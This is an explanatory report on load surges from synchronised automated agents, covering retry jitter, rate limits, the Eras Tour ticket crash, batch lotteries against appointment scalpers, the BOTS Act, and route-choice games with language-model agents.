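Here "attempt" counts the retries from zero, "base" is the longest possible first delay, "cap" is the longest delay allowed, and "random" picks any value in the range with equal probability. With a base of 1 second and a cap of 30 seconds, a client's first delay is between 0 and 1 second. The upper limit then doubles with each retry to 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and stays at 30 seconds after that.

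Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, tested this by simulation in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015). Many clients start at once, each trying to change the same database row. When attempts collide, one succeeds and the others must retry. According to *The default jitter*, a programmer's note on the post, backoff with full jitter needed about a third as many requests as immediate retries but took about 2.5 times as long to finish. Backoff without jitter needed more requests and more time than the jittered versions, and Brooker called it the "clear loser". A compromise called *equal jitter*, in which half of each delay is fixed and half is random, needed slightly more requests than full jitter and took much longer. By 2023, most of AWS's software development kits included backoff with jitter.

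*Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems* reports a test in which many clients submitted batch jobs to one queue. When the clients retried at fixed intervals, the number of jobs completed fell to zero beyond about 400 clients. The queue kept working when they used a method based on exponential backoff.

The formula still needs sensible settings. In the booking example, 9,000 agents are left to retry. With a cap of 30 seconds, their average delay soon reaches 15 seconds, so they send about 600 requests a second to a service that can handle 100. A cap of about 180 seconds would bring that down to 100. Very few programmers would choose such a long delay for a shopping agent, and an agent can't know how many others are waiting.

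Brooker later felt that the 2015 post had made jitter more popular without explaining its limits. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) argues that backoff helps with short spikes, but helps with long overloads only if it reduces the total amount of work. Slowing down reduces the work sent by a small fleet of programs that each wait for one job to finish before starting the next, but not the work sent by a million separate customers, because each customer arrives without knowing that the others have backed off. In Brooker's simulation of a long overload with a very large number of clients, backoff made almost no difference to the extra traffic from retries.

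Delegated agents that each buy one ticket are much more like the million customers. The first 10,000 requests cause the initial damage, and retry rules don't affect them, so the delay has to come before the first attempt.

Amazon's engineers noticed that customers' programs often send requests in the first few seconds of a minute or just after midnight. When they persuaded customers to spread these jobs out, Amazon could do the same work with fewer servers. Amazon also spreads out its own scheduled jobs, giving each machine a delay that stays the same every time, because an overload that recurs in a regular pattern is easier to diagnose than one that occurs at random.

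Programs can also synchronise without a common starting time. Brooker (2015), in *Jitter*, describes simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which systems that exchanged periodic messages over a network began out of sync and gradually synchronised. Adding randomness broke the loop that caused this.

### Rate limits

A service can also protect itself by refusing requests. A *rate limit* caps how many requests one party may make in a given time, and services often enforce it with a *token bucket*. For example, each user might have a bucket that holds up to 10 tokens and gains one token a second. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A user who has sent nothing for 10 seconds can therefore send 10 requests at once, but only one a second after that.

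A per-user rate limit works well against a single user who sends thousands of requests, but it doesn't stop 10,000 users from sending one request each, because every one of them is within the limit. A stricter limit doesn't help, because the service has to allow each user at least one request.

One bucket for the whole service would protect the servers. If it held 100 tokens and gained 100 a second, it would admit 100 of the 10,000 requests at ten o'clock and refuse the other 9,900. But the 9,900 refused agents would all have failed at the same instant, and they may all follow the same retry rule. *The thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026), named after the web's code for "too many requests", gives the example of 100 AI workers that all call within a fifth of a second. Their provider refuses them all, and they return together a second later. If the provider can then accept only 60, the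 other 40 fail together again. The example is hypothetical, but the logic is sound. A limit on total traffic therefore needs either jitter or a way for refused agents to keep their place in line, which ticket sites try to provide with online waiting rooms.

Token buckets are more useful for limiting retries. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) describes a scheme in which each successful request adds a tenth of a token to a client's bucket and each retry uses a whole one. The client can retry as usual when failures are rare, but can make only about one retry for every ten requests when they are common. The booking service's ordinary traffic of 50 requests a second would then grow to about 55 instead of 150, and the service could work off its backlog. Google's engineers use a similar rule, quoted by Redisson, which limits retries to 10% of a client's requests.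 In the general case, this keeps traffic during a widespread failure to 1.1 times its usual level instead of almost three times.

Amazon added this kind of limit to its software development kit in 2016. Its guide recommends token buckets over circuit breakers, which stop all calls once errors pass a threshold, because circuit breakers are hard to test and can slow recovery.

Both schemes rely on each client's record of its own requests, and an agent that starts up to buy one ticket has no such record. A retry budget would probably work better if the company that runs the agents kept a single bucket for all of them.

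### Who bears the delay

Jitter can make agents wait longer for answers than a burst would. If the 10,000 agents start at random times over 200 seconds, they wait an average of 100 seconds before calling. In the simple burst, they got their answers after an average of 50 seconds, and the last answer came after 100. So if the service can queue 10,000 requests and the agents don't time out, they get answers sooner on average when they all call at once. Jitter is worth the delay when a burst would set off timeouts and retries, as in the example where only 1,000 of the 10,000 agents ever got an answer.

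Agents also have a strong incentive to skip the random delay because, as long as the service stays up, calling immediately is faster whether or not the others wait. If all the others spread out, an agent that calls immediately gets its answer in about 20 milliseconds instead of 100 seconds. If all the others call immediately, an agent that waits for its random moment finishes after about 125 seconds on average, while the others average 50. The incentive is even stronger when there are only 500 tickets, since an agent that waits 100 seconds will probably find none left.

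Voluntary delay is therefore a reasonable remedy for backups, weekly reports and other tasks where it hardly matters who goes first. The Amazon guide recommends jitter for tasks that customers start themselves, but only where it doesn't affect their experience. Where going early is an advantage, someone other than the user has to impose the delay. That could be the service, the company that runs the agents, or the law, which already requires a random delay for some electric-car chargers.

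### Load from AI agents in 2026

There is little public evidence that AI agents have overloaded a service by calling it at the same moment. The most direct sign that this is a practical concern comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which users can tell to repeat a task every hour or every morning. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, Claude Code shifts the starting times of these tasks so that sessions don't all call Anthropic's servers at once.

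In March 2026, a recurring task could start late by up to 10% of the time between runs, capped at 15 minutes, according to *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026). By the autumn, Anthropic had raised this to half the time between runs, capped at 30 minutes. For an hourly task, the maximum delay grew from 6 minutes to 30. If users had set 36,000 such tasks for the start of the hour, the change would cut the average rate of new tasks from 100 a second to 20. Anthropic may have made the change because users were scheduling more tasks, but this is a guess.

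The rule does not delay tasks that run every five minutes. They start 15 seconds sooner, because Anthropic's servers would discard a stored copy of the prompt after five full minutes, and delaying the tasks to spread the load would mean repeating work. A one-off task set for the hour or half hour may start up to 90 seconds early, but one set for any other minute starts on time. Anthropic tells users who need exact timing to choose another minute, such as 9:03. This also spreads the load, unless too many users choose 9:03.

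Anthropic gives no figures for the peaks it is trying to avoid. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, gives figures for total growth. It began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided it needed to design for thirty times its current scale, mainly because of AI agents that write software. In its report on nine incidents that degraded its service in May 2026, GitHub (2026) again attributed much of its rapid growth in traffic to AI-assisted work. Rising average load leaves less spare capacity for any surge, but it doesn't show whether the agents' requests coincide or whether agents caused any of the nine incidents.

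Government offices have a related problem. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collected 84 possible cases of AI increasing demand for public services in 11 jurisdictions. Most involved cheap text generation rather than agents acting in unison, so the extra work can build up over weeks without a sudden peak. Fees and other obstacles reduce such demand quickly, but they also make it harder for some people to use services they are entitled to.

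## Ticket sales and appointment booking

Voluntary random delays do little to spread out demand for tickets and scarce appointments, because going early is an advantage. The seller can instead change how it allocates tickets so that nobody gains by arriving first.

### The Eras Tour presale of November 2022

Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller in the United States, opened the presale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour at 10 AM on 15 November 2022. Fans had registered in advance through its Verified Fan scheme for a chance to get an access code, as Semafor explains. Ticketmaster reported four days after the sale that more than 3.5 million people had registered and about 1.5 million of them had received codes. Registered fans outnumbered tickets by nearly two to one, according to a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

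Engadget's *Ticketmaster knows it has a bot problem* reports that more than 14 million visitors came to Ticketmaster's site, many of them bots that buy tickets automatically. Ticketmaster counted 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak and about 250 for each visitor. It still sold more than 2 million tickets in one day, but the site logged some fans out, froze others in the queue and stopped responding to many more.

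Joe Berchtold, the president of Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, blamed the bots when he testified to a Senate committee in January 2023. He said that bot traffic had been three times the highest level Ticketmaster had ever seen. He also said that bots had, for the first time, attacked the servers that handled the access codes, and that Ticketmaster had slowed and even paused sales in response.

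The Senate subcommittee later obtained internal emails that point to a second cause. In one, Ticketmaster's president wrote that "old legacy pages" had gone down. The subcommittee concluded that ageing technology was partly to blame, since the company knew how many people had registered. Both explanations can be true, because a flood of requests breaks the weakest part of a system first. Neither is conclusive, because Live Nation had an incentive to blame outsiders and a phrase in an email is weaker evidence than a technical investigation.

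The crash was also separate from the ticket shortage. When Live Nation's chief executive asked whether the result would have been the same without the outage, a Ticketmaster executive answered that in a smooth sale "we would have left more fans at the front door probably", presumably because the tickets would have run out sooner.

### Fans on one clock, bots with a few owners

Two different surges met on Ticketmaster's site. Fortune (2025) names both, the fans and the attacks by ticket brokers' bots.

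Fans arrived together because the sale had a set opening time. Ticketmaster had given codes to 1.5 million people, and many people without codes also tried to get in. At least 12 million of the 14 million visitors had no code, but that count doesn't separate fans from bots, so it can't be used to work out how bad the morning would have been with fans alone.

The bots came from a few resellers who each controlled many accounts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that the broker Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a single Swift concert, an average of between five and six per account. A limit on each account can't stop this, and neither can a per-user rate limit. The accounts also act alike because one owner directs them all.

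Delegated agents would resemble these bots in speed and timing. A request that arrives a millisecond after sales open adds the same load whether it comes from a reseller's bot or a fan's agent, and the server can't distinguish the two. But unlike resellers' bots, which take tickets away from fans and sell them back at a higher price, agents that each serve one fan would leave the tickets with fans. Blocking is therefore a reasonable response to resellers' bots, but blocking delegated agents would turn away the customers the seller wants.

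### How first come, first served becomes a race

Suppose 10,000 fans each want one of 500 tickets. If they all click by hand, the average fan has a 5% chance of getting one. A fan who gets a fast agent while everyone else still clicks is almost sure of a ticket, so other fans will want agents too. Once all 10,000 have equally fast agents, each fan's chance is 5% again, but all the requests now arrive at once.

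An agent that checks the page ten times a second notices the opening sooner than one that checks once a second. If all 10,000 agents check ten times a second, the site receives 100,000 requests a second before the sale begins.

Speed may also cost money. If a ticket is worth $200 more to a fan than its price, a 5% chance of buying one is worth $10. Together the 10,000 fans might spend up to $100,000 on faster agents, and 9,500 of them would still miss the concert. The consultancy Edgar, Dunn & Company expects AI agents to take over queueing for ticket releases and presents this as a convenience for fans. It would be convenient for the first fans to have such an agent, but their advantage would shrink as other fans got one too.

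### Waiting rooms, lotteries, auctions and names on tickets

*Mechanism design* is the choice of rules under which self-interested people produce an acceptable result. The main options for tickets each reward a different thing instead of speed.

An online *waiting room* can open before the sale and give everyone present a random place in line when the sale starts. It then admits people at a rate the shop can handle. Arriving an hour early is no better than arriving a minute early, so agents have no reason to rush in at the opening second. But if one fan's agent opens ten browser sessions and the site treats each as a separate person, the fan's chance of a ticket rises from 5% to about 40%. If every agent does the same, the waiting room has to hold 100,000 sessions and each fan's chance falls back to 5%.

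In a *registration lottery*, fans sign up over several days and the seller draws the winners. Verified Fan limited who could enter the sale, but people with codes still had to compete for seats on the day. A full lottery would have allotted the tickets themselves and given the winners, say, two days to pay. Spread over a week, 3.5 million registrations come to about six a second. Some days would be busier than others, but a fan whose page froze could try again that evening.

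An *auction* gives tickets to the fans willing to pay the most. Suppose each of the 10,000 fans submits a secret maximum price during the week, and the 500 highest bidders win and all pay the highest losing bid. A fan who wants one ticket can do no better than bid what it is worth to them, and an early bid counts no more than a late one. Resellers can earn little because the auction price is already close to what other fans would pay. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, studied auctions that Ticketmaster ran in the 2000s and found that they roughly doubled performers' revenue and, on average, nearly eliminated resale profit.

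Most performers still sell at fixed prices well below that level. Ticketmaster compared original and resale prices for ten leading tours of 2021, and for nine of them the average resale price was more than double the original, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Low prices let in fans who couldn't win an auction, but they also give resellers the profits that fund their bots.

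Some forms of flexible pricing do not prevent a rush. Ticketmaster's pricing tool adjusts prices during the sale, and the company called the first 15 minutes "key" in a presentation. During a presale for the singer Morgan Wallen, staff asked to slow or pause the queue so that they could change prices while thousands of fans waited. Prices that start high and fall can also cause a rush if many agents have the same target price, because they will all try to buy when the price reaches it. Two economists designed a falling-price sale for Northwestern University's sports tickets that refunds the difference to anyone who paid more than the final price. The refund makes it safer to buy early, which may spread the purchases out.

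*Identity-bound tickets* carry the buyer's name, and staff check it at the door. This makes resale harder, but buyers still have to compete on speed. It works much better when combined with a lottery, and the best evidence for that comes from appointments at public offices.

### Appointment scalpers and the batch lottery

After the Syrian civil war began, German consulates in the Middle East noticed that visa interview slots disappeared almost as soon as they went online, and that many of the people booked never turned up. Scalpers were booking the slots under invented names and selling them for up to $500, according to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021). Bookings required identification, so when a customer paid, the scalper cancelled the fake booking and rebooked the slot in the customer's name before anyone else could take it.

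After the German Foreign Office asked them for help, the economists Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) proposed that the office collect applications for a fixed period, such as a day, and then draw lots for the slots. If someone cancelled, the slot would go into the next day's draw. Their paper, *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2021.

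The model has n *seekers* who want an appointment, m slots and one scalper. Each seeker privately knows what a slot is worth to them. The scalper decides whether to pay a fixed cost to enter the market and, if so, sets a price. Seekers then either buy from the scalper or apply directly, and a buyer pays only if the scalper delivers a slot. Finally, the scalper submits as many applications as the system allows, under customers' names or fake ones.

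For first-come, first-served booking, the model assumes that the scalper is faster than everyone else. The scalper's best strategy is to book all m slots, even before knowing how many customers it will have. Seekers who apply directly then never get a slot, so every seeker who values a slot above the scalper's price buys one from the scalper. The scalper enters whenever the expected sales cover the fixed cost.

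In the batch system, suppose there are more applications than slots. If d seekers apply directly and the scalper submits a applications, every application has the same chance:

Chance of a slot = m/(d + a)

With five seekers, four slots and no fake applications, each seeker has an 80% chance of getting a slot, whether they apply directly or through a scalper. A seeker who values a slot at 75 can expect 0.8 × 75 = 60 from applying directly, but only 0.8 × (75 − 40) = 28 from using a scalper who charges 40. The scalper has no reason to enter the market because no seeker would gain by paying.

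The scalper could still submit a million fake applications and win nearly every slot. But a slot won under a fake name is worthless, because once cancelled it goes back into the draw, where the scalper's customer is one applicant among many. Hakimov and colleagues stress that the system needs both the name check and the draw. If the office didn't check names, the scalper could flood the draw and sell the slots. If it checked names but kept first come, first served, seekers who expected to be too slow would hire the scalper in advance to book for them. This second case closely resembles a market for delegated agents, in which people with legitimate needs pay for the fastest software.

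The scalper might earn something from the lottery by threatening to flood the draw with fake applications unless at least one seeker buys. One purchase would end the threat, since fake applications would then reduce the paying customer's chance too. But each seeker would rather someone else paid. Hakimov and colleagues calculate in the appendix to the published version that, with excess demand, the scalper's expected revenue never exceeds about 0.55 times the highest value anyone places on a slot. That is unlikely to cover the cost of running a business.

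### The experiment in Berlin

The economists tested both systems with 240 people at the Technical University of Berlin, in 40 groups of one scalper and five seekers. Four slots were available in each round. In some rounds all five seekers needed one, and in others only three did. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to a seeker, and entering the market cost the scalper 150 points. Each group played 40 rounds in blocks of five, with two blocks for each combination of system and demand. The table gives the results from the second block of each combination, when the players had some experience.

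| System and demand for the four slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit, in points | Seekers' average payoff, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, five seekers | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| First come, first served, three seekers | 47% | −20.3 | 55 |
| Batch lottery, five seekers | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| Batch lottery, three seekers | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

The profits count scalpers who stayed out as earning zero. The payoffs with five seekers include an adjustment because one of the five had to miss out.

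Scalpers made money only under first come, first served with excess demand, as the model predicts. They earned much less than the predicted 70 points, partly because seekers refused to buy about a quarter of the time when the price was below what the slot was worth to them. Under the batch lottery with five seekers, 29 of the 40 scalpers entered in the first round and only 6 in the last. A scalper entered in 137 rounds under these conditions, and only two of those rounds brought a profit, of 15 points each.

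The rules explain why scalpers stayed out during the lottery rounds much better than experience or boredom does, because most of them came back when first come, first served returned in the second half of the experiment. Their return matters because all groups met the four conditions in the same order, so without it, the scalpers could have just been learning to stay out.

The experiment tested incentives. Its participants used no bots, and the software let the scalper book first, so it didn't measure how far a batch lottery would flatten a surge. A lottery should help because an application at nine in the morning has the same chance as one at four in the afternoon, so an agent loses nothing by waiting for a quiet moment or retrying after a long random delay. If agents still all applied at nine out of habit, the office could ask them to come back later without being unfair to anyone.

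Simpler fixes don't achieve this. The consulates tried releasing cancelled slots after a delay, but the scalpers' software kept checking and still found them first. Releasing new slots at a secret time may even help scalpers, because a person can't check all night as a program can. A refundable deposit also fails under first come, first served. In an example by Hakimov and colleagues, 20 seekers want 15 slots that are worth between 10 and 100 to them, and each booking needs a deposit of 2. The scalper charges 28 and expects a profit of 259. A buyer has a 97% chance of getting a slot, compared with 21% for a direct applicant. With the batch lottery, the same deposit removes even the threat to flood the draw, since the scalper would lose money on every fake application that won.

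### Objections to drawing lots

A lottery is vulnerable to people who enter more than once. If 10,000 fans enter once each for 500 tickets and a reseller enters 90,000 times under invented names, the reseller can expect to win 450 tickets. A lottery without identity checks may therefore be worse than a queue, because it favors whoever creates the most fake accounts rather than whoever is fastest. The seller has to decide how much checking it is willing to do.

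Public offices can check identities easily because they already see every applicant's papers. Checks are harder at stadiums. When demand exceeded supply for 2018 World Cup tickets, FIFA held lotteries, but scalping continued. Hakimov and colleagues note that organisers often announce identity checks and then avoid doing them, perhaps because checks are expensive and empty seats look bad. They suggest checking a small random sample and turning away anyone whose name doesn't match, but they leave open how well this would work. A deposit would also help. If each entry tied up $100 until the draw, the reseller would need $9 million for its 90,000 entries.

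Some people also object that a lottery gives someone who has followed a singer for fifteen years the same chance as someone who is mildly curious. Queues used to favor keen buyers because waiting took effort, but an agent can wait for anyone who asks. Once most buyers have agents, the order of arrival depends much more on software and network connections than on how badly anyone wants to go.

A scalper's price selects people who value a slot highly, or at least those who can pay. In the Berlin experiment, this effect was clear when few slots reached seekers and tiny when all four did. With five seekers and all four slots filled, the winners' average rank, where 1 is the person who valued a slot most, was 2.88 under first come, first served and 3.01 under the lottery. An office can favour need or patience directly. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving people one lot for each period they have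 waited, so someone trying for a fourth day would have four times as many lots as a newcomer. Urgent cases could also get extra lots.

Delegated agents raise a problem that the Berlin players didn't have. If entry is free and effortless, an agent may enter every draw its user might care about. The odds then fall for people who really want to go, and more winners fail to pay or turn up. Parents in Stockholm similarly put newborn babies on the waiting list for rented flats, because the wait has reached 20 years. A deposit or a binding promise to buy would discourage casual entries, but either is a heavier burden for people with little money.

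Batching also makes everybody wait. A day's delay hardly matters for a passport appointment three weeks away or a concert next summer, but a doctor's office booking same-day appointments would need much shorter batches or a separate rule for emergencies.

### The BOTS Act and agents that buy for fans

A US law against ticket bots, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, forbids anyone to circumvent the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce ticket limits or rules on the order of purchase. The FTC's August 2025 lawsuit against Key Investment Group was only its second enforcement action under the Act in nearly a decade, according to the National Consumers League, a consumer group.

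The FTC says Key Investment Group bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster and took in about $64 million from resale, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Trump targets scalpers*. PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics* reports the company's reply that it had used standard web browsers, not unlawful software, and that the FTC was misreading the Act.

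In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster themselves. They allege that Ticketmaster chose to "turn a blind eye" to brokers who evaded its limits because it also earns money on resales (Claims Journal, 2025). Live Nation rejects the allegation. In an October 2026 court filing, it called the suit a "perversion" of the Bots Act, arguing that the suit punishes Ticketmaster for what scalpers do (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*).

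The FTC alleged that the broker Elite Events employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, who bought tickets through fictitious accounts and disguised internet addresses, so the case didn't depend on bots. These workers used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a limit of six per buyer. The FTC's July 2026 settlement sets a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the defendants have to pay only $300,000 because they can't afford the rest.

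The largest case so far began on 15 October 2026, when the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a broker in San Diego. Prosecutors allege that it bought 18.5 million tickets to at least 83,000 events for more than $1.3 billion and made nearly $121 million by reselling them (Alston, 2026, *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*). The alleged gain averages about $6.50 on a $70 ticket. With margins that thin, a modest rise in the cost of running fake accounts might make much of the business unprofitable.

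The lawsuits have not ended the surges. Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (November 2026) reported that bots were delaying presales and contributing to cancellations. One ticket platform blocked more than 40 million bot attempts in a month, according to UK government research cited in Anderson's *The bots are stealing the last human part of music* (2026). A single program can make thousands of attempts, so the figure is a better measure of load than of the number of resellers.

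None of these cases involved an AI agent buying for a fan. The Act forbids circumvention, not automation itself, so an agent that joins the ordinary queue and buys two tickets for its user probably doesn't break it. An agent that poses as a human to get past a bot filter is much more likely to break it, even if its user only wants to take a friend to a concert.

Ticketmaster's rules are stricter than the Act. Its terms ban buying with bots, scripts or automated tools, and the company can cancel the order or close the account, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Automated Purchasing (Anti-Bot Policy)*. The ban applies to both brokers and fans.

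At the same time, Ticketmaster wants AI systems to send it customers. Its ChatGPT app finds events and shows ticket options, but users have to buy on Ticketmaster's own site, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Ticketmaster launches app within ChatGPT, bringing event discovery to OpenAI’s chatbot*. Through this app, an AI system can tell a million fans about the same concert, but each of them still has to complete the purchase at human speed. Ticketmaster's rival SeatGeek launched a ChatGPT app earlier.

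That restraint may not last if payment systems for unattended agents, such as Google's, spread. A seller that still sold tickets first come, first served would then have to distinguish a fan's agent from a reseller's within milliseconds. With a lottery that allows one entry per verified person, the seller would have days to check the names, and it wouldn't matter whether a human or an agent had filled in the form.

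## Drivers following the same route advice

Nobody controls who gets space on most roads, so it can't be allocated by lottery the way a seller can allocate tickets. Drivers have to spread themselves out instead, and a navigation app that they all follow can make this harder or easier.

### Two roads and one app

Suppose 1,000 commuters drive to the same city every morning, either through a town or around it on a bypass. The town road is short but narrow, and takes 10 + *a*/25 minutes when *a* drivers use it. The bypass is longer but wider, and takes 30 + *b*/100 minutes when *b* drivers use it. Everyone follows one app, which recommends the road that was faster the day before.

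On Monday all the drivers go through town, which takes 50 minutes, while the empty bypass would have taken 30. The app recommends whichever road was faster the day before, so on Tuesday they all take the bypass. That trip takes 40 minutes, while the town road would have taken 10, so on Wednesday they all go through town again. Everyone who follows the app ends up on the slower road each day, and the average trip takes 45 minutes.

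Neither road is better when

10 + a/25 = 30 + (1,000 − a)/100

which gives a = 600. With 600 drivers in town and 400 on the bypass, both roads take 34 minutes and nobody can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

The average would fall further, to 32 minutes, if 400 drivers went through town and 600 took the bypass, with trips of 26 and 36 minutes. But each bypass driver could then save about 10 minutes by switching, so drivers acting in their own interest would shift back towards the split where everyone takes 34 minutes. Drivers can get from 45 minutes to 34 just by spreading out, but getting to 32 requires some of them to accept a slower road.

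### The El Farol bar and the minority game

In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur described a similar problem at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every Thursday, 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come, and they know only how many came in earlier weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong. If they all expect 40 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does.

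Arthur gave simulated people different rules of thumb for predicting bar attendance, such as last week's figure or the past month's average, and let them switch to whichever rule had worked best. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) recount in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* that attendance kept fluctuating around an average of 60%.

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduced the problem to what is now called the minority game. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win a point. All players remember only which side won the last M rounds. A strategy is a table with one choice for each possible history, so with M = 3 there are 8 histories and 2^8 = 256 possible strategies. Each player draws a few strategies at random, tracks how well each would have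 done, and plays the one with the best record.

With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win, and a more lopsided split leaves fewer winners. In Challet and Zhang's simulations, attendance swung around one half, and the swings were smaller when players had longer memories. The players were entirely selfish, but they held different strategy tables, so they didn't all react alike.

Challet and Zhang then repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. The swings shrank over time when they made small random changes to the copies' strategies, but with perfect copies, clones eventually filled the population and the waste became enormous. The best player's strategies had worked well against a varied crowd and were much less useful once everyone had them. The same could happen if all users choose whichever AI model performs best on its own.

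### Why identical agents have to randomise

If 1,000 agents run the same deterministic program on the same information, they all give the same answer, so either all 1,000 drivers take the town road or none do. A more intelligent program may work out that 600 drivers should go through town, but each agent still can't tell whether its own driver should be one of them. Something has to make the agents' answers differ, such as different information, different instructions or chance.

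Using chance in this way is called a *mixed strategy*. If every agent takes the town road with probability 0.6, both roads take about 34 minutes on average, so no agent can do better by choosing differently. The number of drivers in town still varies, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15.5. A change of that size alters the time on the town road by about 37 seconds, but the average trip is less than a second longer than it would be with exactly 600 drivers in town.

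Random variation matters more when there is a sharp limit. If 100 people each go to El Farol with probability 0.6, attendance has a standard deviation of about 4.9, and the bar is too crowded on about 54% of evenings. Lowering the probability to 0.5 cuts that to under 3%, but the average crowd falls to 50, so some people stay home who could have had a pleasant evening.

Agents don't need to know the right probability in advance. If one in ten of the drivers on the slower road switched each day, the number in town would soon swing between about 540 and 640, instead of between 0 and 1,000.

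Language models are poor at choosing different actions from one another. In the tests in *Theory of Scene* (2026), several agents each had to choose a different target. With identical prompts and a temperature of zero, they completed none of the tests, and giving them public roles such as leader and follower didn't help. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model did well in games that reward matching but badly in games that require different actions. Knowing that they were identical didn't help the copies decide which of them should do what.

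People seem better than language models at choosing differently from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes an experiment that paid both to give either the same answer as a partner or a different one. When they were paid to differ, the models' answers stayed as similar as before while people's answers diverged, according to a summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026).

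A random number generator would solve most of this problem. Mori and Johnson recommend that the language model set the probability and that a separate random draw determine the decision.

### What navigation apps have done to traffic

Real drivers leave at different times and don't all use an app, so the evidence suggests that real traffic is closer to the 34-minute equilibrium than to the daily swings.

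Alexandre Bayen's group at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied this most closely around the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, reports that weekday peak traffic leaving the freeway at one exit tripled between 2014 and 2017. Between 2014 and 2015, trips on routes through local streets became about 20% slower, while the freeway's travel time stayed roughly the same. During heavy congestion, the freeway and the local routes took about the same time, as they would in equilibrium. Cabannes considers navigation apps the likely cause, but the detectors only counted cars and couldn't identify which drivers were following an app.

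In the group's simulations, apps lost their advantage as more drivers used them. In a model of the Los Angeles network, one side road stopped being a shortcut once more than 35% of drivers used apps. In a simulation of the I-210, the apps' predictions became less useful above about 30% app use, because they ignored the apps' own effect on traffic. In slides, Bayen (2016) says that real routing generally ignored this effect too, and that each app company lacked information about its competitors' recommendations.

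These percentages show when app users lose their advantage, but not when traffic as a whole slows down. Cabannes found that rising app use made every driver faster in one small test network and every driver slower in another. The second result is a form of *Braess's paradox*, in which adding a route makes everyone's trip longer.

For example, 1,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow bridge that takes n/50 minutes when n drivers cross it, and a stretch of motorway that always takes 25 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and the trip takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes. Then an app shows everyone a lane that connects the two bridges and avoids both motorways. Crossing a second bridge takes at most 20 minutes, less than the 25 minutes on the motorway, so everyone takes the lane. Both bridges now carry all 1,000 drivers, and the trip takes 40 minutes. *Informational Braess'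 Paradox* (2016) identifies the road networks in which extra information can slow down even the drivers who receive it.

*The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (Madrigal, 2018) describes one of Bayen's simulations of a freeway accident. With 20% of drivers using mapping apps, so many left the freeway that queues at the exits blocked it further.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. When all drivers followed a service, they used up to 14% fewer stretches of road between them. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as use rose, but for most services the benefit faded between 60% and 80% use.

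The results varied a lot by city. In Milan, emissions kept falling as more drivers used the Google and TomTom services, and were 19–22% lower at full use. In Rome, Bing Maps cut emissions most at 20% use, but at full use it raised them by 9% compared with no use. Cornacchia and colleagues report emissions, which are only a rough guide to travel times. They also used routes based on typical traffic, not live reports, so the study can't show whether drivers switch back and forth between roads. They cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which Google's routes cut travel times by 6.5%, so widespread use of an app doesn't have to make traffic worse.

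### Language-model agents in congestion games

The daily swings do appear in experiments with language models. In a driving game run by Ezaki and colleagues, 50 agents chose between two identical roads each morning. Without a traffic report, nearly all of them changed roads every morning. The researchers also tested three kinds of daily message, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each condition. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini without its reasoning mode.

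| Daily message to every agent | Typical average trip, in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 |

Trips would average 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 60.8 if each chose by coin flip. The warning stopped the swings but created a lasting jam. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. None of the ten populations got out of the jam in 40 further rounds.

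Results varied by model. The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither got stuck on one road. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, got stuck even when it received the tip without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes.

Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw travel times or the tip with the warning. A group of that size would also average 62 minutes if each person chose by flipping a coin. People weren't choosing at random, though, because some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out.

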